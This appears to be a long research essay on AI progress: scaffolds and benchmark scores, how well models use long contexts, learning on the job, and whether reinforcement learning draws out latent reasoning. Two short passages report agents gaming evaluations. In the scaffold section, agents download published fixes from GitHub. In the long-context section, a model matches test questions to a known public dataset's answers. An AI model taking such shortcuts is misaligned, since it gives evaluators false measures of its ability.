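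Much of the benefit came from the extra attempts, so the system is also an example of test-time compute. Using judges to choose among the attempts helped too. On the public puzzles, it produced seven more correct answers than a majority vote would have, and accounted for 13% of the total cost. Land expects the gap between systems like his and the best single model to narrow. He says that models released after he submitted his system in December 2025 had already begun to close the gap at a fraction of the price.

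### A hundred lines of code

The SWE-agent team later built a minimal version, mini-SWE-agent, to see how much of the original a stronger model still needed. It has no special file viewer, editor or search command. SWE-bench (2025) describes its main component as less than 100 lines of code, and the team's SWE-bench software page reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The team uses it for a leaderboard that compares models, so that differences in scaffolding don't affect the ranking.

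Liu and Han tested whether more elaborate scaffolds still do better. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source rival of Claude Code, and blocked internet access because agents had been downloading the published fixes from GitHub. Because results vary by chance, they also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier studies had not done. In one study they cite, ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

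No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.4% with OpenCode and 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent.

Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8–9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Costs varied more than scores. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

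Other tests had similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for openly available models, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy on a newer set of programming problems. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), three scaffolds made only a modest difference to the quality of investment-banking work by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but a large difference to how long it took.

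METR looked at longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial agents with METR's own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. GPT-5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

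Neither commercial agent was significantly better. When the researcher resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR concedes that its versions of both products were a little rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better in it.

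This partly answers a criticism of METR. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's measurements miss it. Someone on METR's side pointed out in the same discussion that METR has tested both. But people usually check on these agents while the agents work, and nobody does so in METR's tests. Claude Code may make a programmer more productive without making the model any better at working alone.

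### Does training absorb the scaffold?

One explanation for these small differences is that developers find out which prompts and tools help, then train the next model to do the same things without them. The clearest example is chain of thought, which began as a prompting trick before OpenAI trained o1 to reason that way by default.

Results on SWE-bench Verified seem to fit. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds that span 20 points, from 33.6% to 53.6%. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 run from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that 4-point range may reflect the difference between the two models. For Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found a range of 2 points.

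However, a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points. Switching from the weakest scaffold to the best cut the number of unsolved problems by 30% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16% with Opus 4 and 4.5, and 29% with Opus 5.5. By this measure, the benefit has not clearly shrunk. The Opus 5.5 figure depends on a difference of only 2 points, though, and Brand and Denain estimate that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, so the model was probably close to the highest possible score.

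The hardest problems in Liu and Han's study are more informative because models had room to improve on them. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model, solved 10 or 11 of the 45 with Claude Code, 11 with OpenCode and 13–15 with mini-SWE-agent. Opus 5.5 solved 36–38 with all three tools. More elaborate tools gave neither model a clear advantage, although with only 45 problems the study could easily have missed a difference of several points.

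Outside ordinary programming, scaffolds still make a large difference to strong models. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of problems in analysing biological data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a minimal scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness from Latch. Claude Code and the Latch harness helped mostly with tasks that took many steps and some programming. METR had found no benefit from Claude Code for the same model on METR's own tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models heavily on software engineering and much less on spatial biology. If so, the gap between scaffolds on SpatialBench should narrow once developers train models on more spatial biology.

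The gap on ARC-AGI-3 has a different cause and may not narrow in the same way. Better memory handling raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and its successor's by 36, though on different sets of games. Although training can teach a model to plan, check its work and use a command line, it cannot store in the weights what the model learns while playing a new game, so software has to keep that record.

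Training can also make a model more dependent on a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while models without that training varied much less. OpenAI's models may be an example, since OpenAI trains them with their past reasoning available and they do badly without it.

If training does absorb a scaffold's contribution, the gain becomes part of the next model's score. This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's claim that unhobbling adds a lot, but adding the scaffold's 2024 gain to the improvement in later models would count some of it twice. Better scaffolds would also be unlikely to provide a steady yearly gain on tasks that models have trained for. Liu and Han mention one such case, in which 35 successive versions of a harness brought no significant improvement for a fixed model while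 nearly doubling its token use.

### Why points do not convert into compute

| Model | Benchmark | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Gain in points | Cost, weaker to stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | Search program, no loop: 2.67% | SWE-agent: 18.00% | 15.3 | $0.13 to $1.67 per solved problem |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | Command line: 11.00% | SWE-agent: 18.00% | 7.0 | $1.46 to $1.67 per solved problem |
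| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent: 23% | Agentless: 33.2% | 10.2 | unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | General-purpose: 34% | SWE-agent: 68% | 34 | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SpatialBench | Minimal: 38.4% | Latch: 61.7% | 23.3 | unknown |
| GPT-5.2 (with two other models in the stronger scaffold) | ARC-AGI-2 | Alone: 52.9% | Land's system: 72.9% | 20.0 | $1.90 to $38.99 per puzzle |
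| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | Official harness: 13.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction: 38.3% | 25.0 | one-sixth of the output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | ARC-AGI-3, non-public games | Standard: 62.7% | Provider Adapter: 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 to $17,332 for the whole test |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 problems | mini-SWE-agent: 93.1% | Claude Code: 95.1% | 2.0 | unknown |

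It would be wrong to average these gains, because the weaker set-up ranges from no agent at all to a good minimal one, and researchers are more likely to publish a large gap than a small one. Some of the tests are also very small. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold raised GPT-4o's average score on a customer-service test from 0.400 to 0.667. That is a gain of four tasks out of 15, and scores varied by about half that much by chance.

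As with METR's results for GPT-4, converting a gain into training compute requires knowing how many points ten times more compute would add in the weaker scaffold. SWE-agent's tools added 7 points over a plain command line. That gain would equal one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute if ten times more compute also added 7 points, and 3.5 OOMs if it added 2.

Measuring the effect of training compute alone would require a series of models that differ only in training compute, all running in the same scaffold. The mini-SWE-agent leaderboard runs every model in the same loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that scores on it rose by 24 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic could have changed the training data, the algorithms and the post-training between those models, so the gain can't be attributed to compute alone.

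The curve may also be far from straight. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The 36 points that Astra gained from the Provider Adapter are nearly five times the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but about two-thirds of the improvement from Sol to Astra.

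## Did longer context let models learn a job?

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when software managed its memory. Aschenbrenner had expected longer context windows to solve much of the memory problem. In Situational Awareness, he claims that a small model with, say, 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. He also thinks a very long context might "onboard" a model the way a month at work onboards a new employee.

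His evidence for the claim about model size is a chart from Google's report on Gemini 1.5. It shows how well two models, Pro and the much cheaper Flash, predict the next token as they see more text. A model that has read half a novel will predict the rest better, if only because it has seen the characters' names. That is a real gain, but predicting the next token doesn't test whether a model can act on what it has read, as an employee must.

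### How much of the window can a model use?

A model's advertised context window is the longest text it accepts, but the model may use only a small part of that text well. Researchers usually tested this by hiding one sentence in a long document and asking about it, and most models did almost perfectly. But the question normally shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words.

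*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of those shared words. For example, a model might read that a character lives beside the Colosseum and then have to say who has been to Italy. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. All but two of the models fell below half their short-text score at that length, although their developers claimed that all of them supported at least 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Aschenbrenner's example of a long-context model, accepted 2 million tokens but stayed close to its short-text score only up to about 2,000.

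Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models do worse on long inputs simply because they fail to find the right sentence. They split short problems in arithmetic, programming and general knowledge into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word.

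Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, about as many as when the problems were short. Its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then replaced the filler essays with blank space, and the scores still dropped. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. At 30,000 tokens, both small models they tested lost at least 7.9 points on every task. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias about where in a text information appears.

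Larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems and 1 on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on arithmetic. A Claude model apparently lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but that figure is doubtful because the paper gives two different version numbers for the model and prints identical results for two of the four tests.

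Aschenbrenner could object that he was writing about relevant tokens, whereas these researchers padded their texts with irrelevant ones. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about model size. It is a weaker defence of his claim about onboarding, because most of a company's message history is irrelevant to any one task.

By 2026, the best models could use much more of their windows. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on eight abilities, most of them with texts from 8,000 to 1 million tokens long. Each model's overall score averaged its results across lengths. When the maximum length rose from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, this score fell by 24.3% for the average model but only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

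The losses depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2's average for finding information fell from 88 to 47, and its average for answering questions fell from 75 to 31. But it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in the context, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is encouraging for the onboarding idea, because a new employee also learns from examples. Some of the other losses may reflect missing text rather than poor use of it, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window.

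Models still have trouble following long conversations. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests whether they understand long online discussions, which are a rough stand-in for a company's Slack history. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 out of 100, or 66.7 when it reasoned step by step first.

Small models remain the weakest, which weighs against the idea that a long context can make up for size. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes NoLiMa scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. A new method, which adjusts how the model represents the position of each word, raised the 32,000-token score only to 8.3%.

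Some long-context scores are also too high. In a 131,000-token test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset behind the questions and wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions to the known answers. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing context, leaves such tasks out of its results.

### What did Gemini learn from the Kalamang book?

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that a model can learn from its context is that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned Kalamang, a rare language, from a textbook and a dictionary. He writes that the model translated from English into Kalamang "at human-level".

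Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the human in that comparison was not a fluent Kalamang speaker, may have learned from the test sentences along the way, and graded both the model's translations and their own. Each direction of translation had only 50 test sentences, all short and easy.

Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which part of the grammar book had helped. The book is about 500 pages long. Less than a fifth of its text is Kalamang sentences and words with English translations, and the rest explains the grammar. They separated the two parts and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than Pro, which was too expensive. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely a translation matches a reference version.

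| Material in the context | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's sentences, a word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
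| The whole book, the word list and the same 400 sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book did 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues think this is because the explanations contain extra Kalamang words. They could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in it, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that.

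Gemini did learn something from its context, since its scores roughly tripled. It seems to have picked up words and patterns from examples and made little use of the rules. But it could use grammatical information in another form. When Aycock and colleagues gave it the examples together with a list of the language's main features, it got better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

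These results are for one model from 2024. If they apply to office work, a model would learn more from a folder of finished reports than from a handbook on how to write them. A company has both, but much of what people learn in their first month, such as why a client rejected a report, may be in neither.

The experiment also gives some evidence that a small model with the right information in its context can beat a large one without it, but that the advantage disappears once the large model has a page or two of good examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.1 at translating into English with the book's examples in its context, while Gemini, presumably a larger model, scored 12.7 with nothing in its context. But Gemini reached 33.4 with only 800 well-chosen tokens. Llama didn't match that with any of the prompts, even one of 29,400 tokens, unless Aycock and colleagues had also trained it on the book's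 sentences.

### Can a model improve on the job?

Patel raises a more basic objection to onboarding in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they get better at it. They notice their mistakes, remember what their colleagues liked and pick up small improvements. He says language models don't learn this way, and he calls their lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

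He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He could adjust the prompt, but he couldn't coach the model as he would a human editor.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes became.

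He does see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs and explained his changes. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his taste.

If Patel is right, "unhobbling" is the wrong word here, because a model that can't turn experience into lasting skill has no hidden ability for a longer context window to release. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. His "missing middle" is the same gap, but he expected new training methods to close it, while Patel saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

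Some of Patel's critics think he underrates existing tools. Miessler argues in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that these limits apply only to people who don't use the tools fully, and that a hundred hours is not much practice. That may explain some of Patel's poor results, but skilled use doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't answer his objection about learning.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a better answer in a reply to the essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples to learn the same thing, but he sees these as differences of degree, and thinks both are shrinking. He also doubts that learning was the main limit in 2025. In software engineering, models did worse than people who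 had only three hours for a task, too little time to learn much on the job.

### Notes, search, summaries and training

Developers have several ways to carry experience from one session to the next.

The simplest is a memory file. The agent writes down what it wants to remember, such as a client's preferred format, and the software puts the file into the context at the start of the next session. This is close to Patel's saxophone lesson, and it preserves only what the agent thinks to write down. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this loses useful information, since Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its own notes than when the software also kept its reasoning. But that test covers memory within a game, not over weeks of work.

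Another method, retrieval, uses software to search a large collection and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. In the Kalamang experiment, retrieval produced a better score for translation into Kalamang than the whole book did, with less than a hundredth of the tokens. Du and colleagues tried having the model itself copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only those facts. On arithmetic problems with 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a harder question-answering test, where it had less lost accuracy to recover.

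Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage. An agent that doesn't suspect a client has an unusual rule about invoices may never look for one, while an experienced colleague would remember it.

Compaction replaces the agent's own history with a summary when the history gets long. Patel thought this would be unreliable outside software engineering, and he had trouble with it even there. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

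Later tests look much better. In *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compacted their history often enough to stay within a short context, usually 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. The tests included fixing software, searching Wikipedia and serving simulated customers. For questions about very long documents, the models read parts of the document from a file. They lost little or no accuracy. On long programming tasks, performance didn't collapse even when the model compacted its history after every action.

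Short contexts also cost less. For three large open models, Belcak and colleagues estimate that each token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much to generate with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They conclude that models may not need long contexts. If so, Aschenbrenner was right that agents would come to handle far more than a few pages of material, but wrong about how, because the model reads a little at a time and keeps a summary.

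The tests don't settle Patel's complaint, though. In each test, the model works on one task with a clear end, so a good summary only has to record what it has done and what remains. A person who works with an editor for six months picks up hundreds of small preferences, and it's hard to know in advance which ones a summary should keep.

Training a model on a firm's own data comes closest to how people learn a job, because it changes the model's weights. Aycock and colleagues spent an hour on a single chip training a small translation model on the book's Kalamang sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its context. But when they trained Gemini on those sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than both the small model and a Gemini that had the sentences only in its context. They suspect that Gemini's extensive earlier training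 interfered.

The Gemini result supports Aschenbrenner's remark that models learn far more from a textbook in context than from training on it. It also suggests that a company may struggle to teach a general-purpose model its business by training on its files, at least with the simple method used here.

Greenblatt thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Patel anticipates this objection, saying that his editors improved without anyone building a special training course for each part of their job. He can imagine a model that turns feedback into its own practice problems, but thinks it would be very hard to build.

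A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, expects developers to find a cruder solution first: training a model further every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes more and more real work. He sees a 50% chance that models will learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. His date is four years earlier than Patel's, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then. His forecast therefore assumes that agents can become excellent programmers without this kind of learning.

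### How far has onboarding come?

GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens when it was released. An agent in 2026 can search a large codebase or set of documents, keep a running summary and use what it finds in its task, so the model no longer needs to hold everything in its context at once. This is a large part of what Aschenbrenner meant by reading the company's documents.

The evidence is much weaker that agents improve over a month on the job as a new employee does. None of these experiments follows an agent through weeks of work for one employer. A suitable test would give an agent comparable assignments in its first and fourth weeks and count the corrections it needed each time. If memory files and summaries were enough, the number should fall about as fast as it does for a new employee with the same supervisor.

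According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), AI companies were paying to train models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work, as people do without practising every program they might need beforehand. But a company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies, so teaching common skills in advance may be cheaper even if each copy can also learn. The spending is therefore stronger evidence that models couldn't yet learn these skills on their own than that they wouldn't be able to soon.

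In the same month, Patel also predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be a real advance. He thought learning at a human level might take another five to ten years, just as models were still getting better at learning from examples in their context years after GPT-3 could do it in 2020.

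## Were the abilities latent, or did new training create them?

An agent that learns a job over several months may need training methods that developers don't yet have. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thought reasoning would need much less, since the model "already has most of the raw capabilities" and perhaps "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) would teach it the few skills it lacked.

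The reasoning models that followed did far better than GPT-4 on hard problems. This may be because they learned something new, or only because they do reliably what their base models already did occasionally.

### What would show that an ability was latent?

An ability is latent if the base model already has it but doesn't show it in ordinary use. The most direct evidence is that the unchanged base model produces a correct solution when sampled differently or more often. Less direct evidence is that a very small amount of training brings the ability out. If a student goes from failing a calculus exam to passing it after an afternoon's advice on exam technique, the student must already have known some calculus.

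If a base model never solves a problem in any practical number of attempts, and can solve it only after long, expensive training, that is evidence against the ability having been latent. Expensive training alone is weaker evidence, because the training method may just be inefficient.

Whether an ability is latent is also a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has the ability in some sense, though nobody could rely on it.

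Aschenbrenner's claim covers short problems better than long projects, which he concedes will take "a new kind of training".

### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek that comes close to Aschenbrenner's proposal. They took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it to reason without showing it any human solutions. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. The training then repeated these steps:

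1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question.
2. Software checks each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program on test cases. It rewards correct answers and the right format.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

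If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the algorithm reinforces those 4 and discourages the other 12. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore depends on the model already solving the problem some of the time.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, the olympiad qualifying exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

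*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, reports that the reinforcement learning took 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts in each. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it before learning from it, but the total is still small. DeepSeek puts the cost of renting the chips at $202,000.

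Some of the improvement came from raising a limit on how much the model could write. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times more common in the model's attempts during training, and "wait", which had hardly appeared early on, became frequent after step 8,000.

Memorised answers probably explain little of the result. The AIME problems were public before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024, and DeepSeek admits that its filters could have missed paraphrased copies. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff.

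Guo and colleagues interpret the experiment much as Aschenbrenner would. They conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it.

### A thousand examples, or none

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less training in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and picked 1,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. They had one of Google's reasoning models write out a solution to each, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate those solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

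"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also used a technique called budget forcing. When the model generates the signal to stop reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
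| After 1,000 examples, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's version, after 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, and only 53.6% of the solutions in this set were correct, so the model must mainly have learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further improvement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

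That goes a little too far. The experiment shows that Qwen needed little teaching, but not that it would have found this way of working by itself. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the extra training took the model from 8 correct answers to 15. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, since 1,000 random ones worked much worse. Qwen's developers had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it wasn't a raw base model, and in the experiment it was copying a stronger model.

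Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided these problems by not training the model further. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and they changed how software uses those probabilities to pick one.

Suppose a careful first step leads to a single answer with probability 0.40, while a hasty first step leads to three different answers with probability 0.20 each. The hasty first step then has a total probability of 0.60, against 0.40 for the careful one. A common method of sharpening a model's choices might square these two numbers, which favours the hasty step even more, by 0.36 to 0.16. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of each complete answer to a power. Squaring the answers' probabilities gives the careful step 0.40² = 0.16 and the hasty one 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, which favours the careful step.

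No program can list every possible answer, so this one approximates the result. It writes an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one, and sometimes keeps it even if the model doesn't. It repeats this many times.

On MATH-500, this method nearly matched the same models after reinforcement learning. It sometimes did better on programming problems, which that training did not cover. Because the weights never changed, the ability must have been in the model already. However, the experiment used models with only about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the reinforcement learning was far less extensive than R1-Zero's. The method also used much more computation for each answer.

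### What happens with 100 attempts?

Karan and Du were responding to a dispute about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it measures the share of problems the model can solve at all. The invented example below has four problems.

| Problem | Base model's chance per attempt | Chance after reinforcement learning |
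|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 2% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| **Average with 1 attempt (pass@1)** | **10.5%** | **about 44%** |
| **Average with 100 attempts (pass@100)** | **about 72%** | **50%** |

After training, the model is four times as accurate on its first attempt. But with 100 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve problems A and B, and has an 87% chance of solving C, which the trained model never solves.

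Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

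With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On the easier of two benchmarks, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. The programming results are hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

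The base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training models in practice, describes a similar but smaller effect, in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

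These results are good evidence that the abilities were latent, and they suggest that reinforcement learning left much of that latent ability unused. After training with any of six common algorithms, a model's accuracy on its first attempt was still more than 40 points below its base model's accuracy when allowed 256 attempts.

But the same results imply a limit on what this kind of unhobbling can add. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, it can't take a model beyond what pretraining made possible. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the score at every number of attempts. But the new ability then comes from the stronger model, which someone has to build first.

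Pass@k also overstates how useful the base model is in practice. A user who receives 256 different answers still has to find the right one. Software can often do this in mathematics contests and programming, but a person would have to read through 256 versions of a business plan. Getting the model to give the right answer first therefore makes it much more useful, even if the model gains no new ability. This is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by unhobbling.

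### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually let a model overtake its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes research claiming that it can, and that models given unfamiliar kinds of problems and enough time discover solutions they could not reach before. The review calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already does well, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

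*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of material.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that produced a target behaviour in only about 0.5% of its attempts. Rewarding only complete success failed to teach the behaviour, but changing the reward to credit partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

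The experiment shows that training can make a very rare behaviour common, but it is less convincing as evidence that training can create a new ability. At 0.5% per attempt, the untrained model would have had a 72% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts, so it already had the ability by the standard Yue and colleagues used.

Partial rewards matter more for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. With thirty steps, it will succeed about once in a billion. A model rewarded only at the end would almost never get a reward, even though it can do every step. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, in the worst case, training that rewards only final answers needs exponentially many checked attempts to improve much on the base model.

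The thirty-step task doesn't fit neatly into either side of the dispute. The model has all the parts of the solution, but it has almost no chance of putting them together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that one can't say what reinforcement learning does without first asking what the base model can do. Qu proposes measuring whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part separately. This gives three situations:

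| What the base model can do | What further training has to do |
|---|---|
| It sometimes produces the whole solution | Make the solution more likely (amplification) |
| It can do the parts but does not combine them | Teach it to combine them (composition) |
| It lacks some of the parts | Teach it the missing parts (acquisition) |

Qu tested the idea only on artificial tasks with three small models, so it is more a proposal than an established result. But it makes Aschenbrenner's claim easier to assess. The results on contest mathematics mostly belong in the first row. A month-long software project is more likely to belong in the second, because a model may be able to write each function and run each test but not keep the whole project on course. When Aschenbrenner writes that a model needs a few extra skills "to put it all together", he is describing the composition of parts he calls "raw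 capabilities".

On this reading, he could be right that models already had the component skills in 2024 and still have underestimated the work of combining them. Learning to combine skills is real learning, and R1-Zero and s1 don't show that it takes little training for long tasks.

### Is it still a small amount of training?

R1-Zero needed little reinforcement learning, and the same was probably true of the earliest reasoning models. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's priorities had changed. According to a September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI "focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model".

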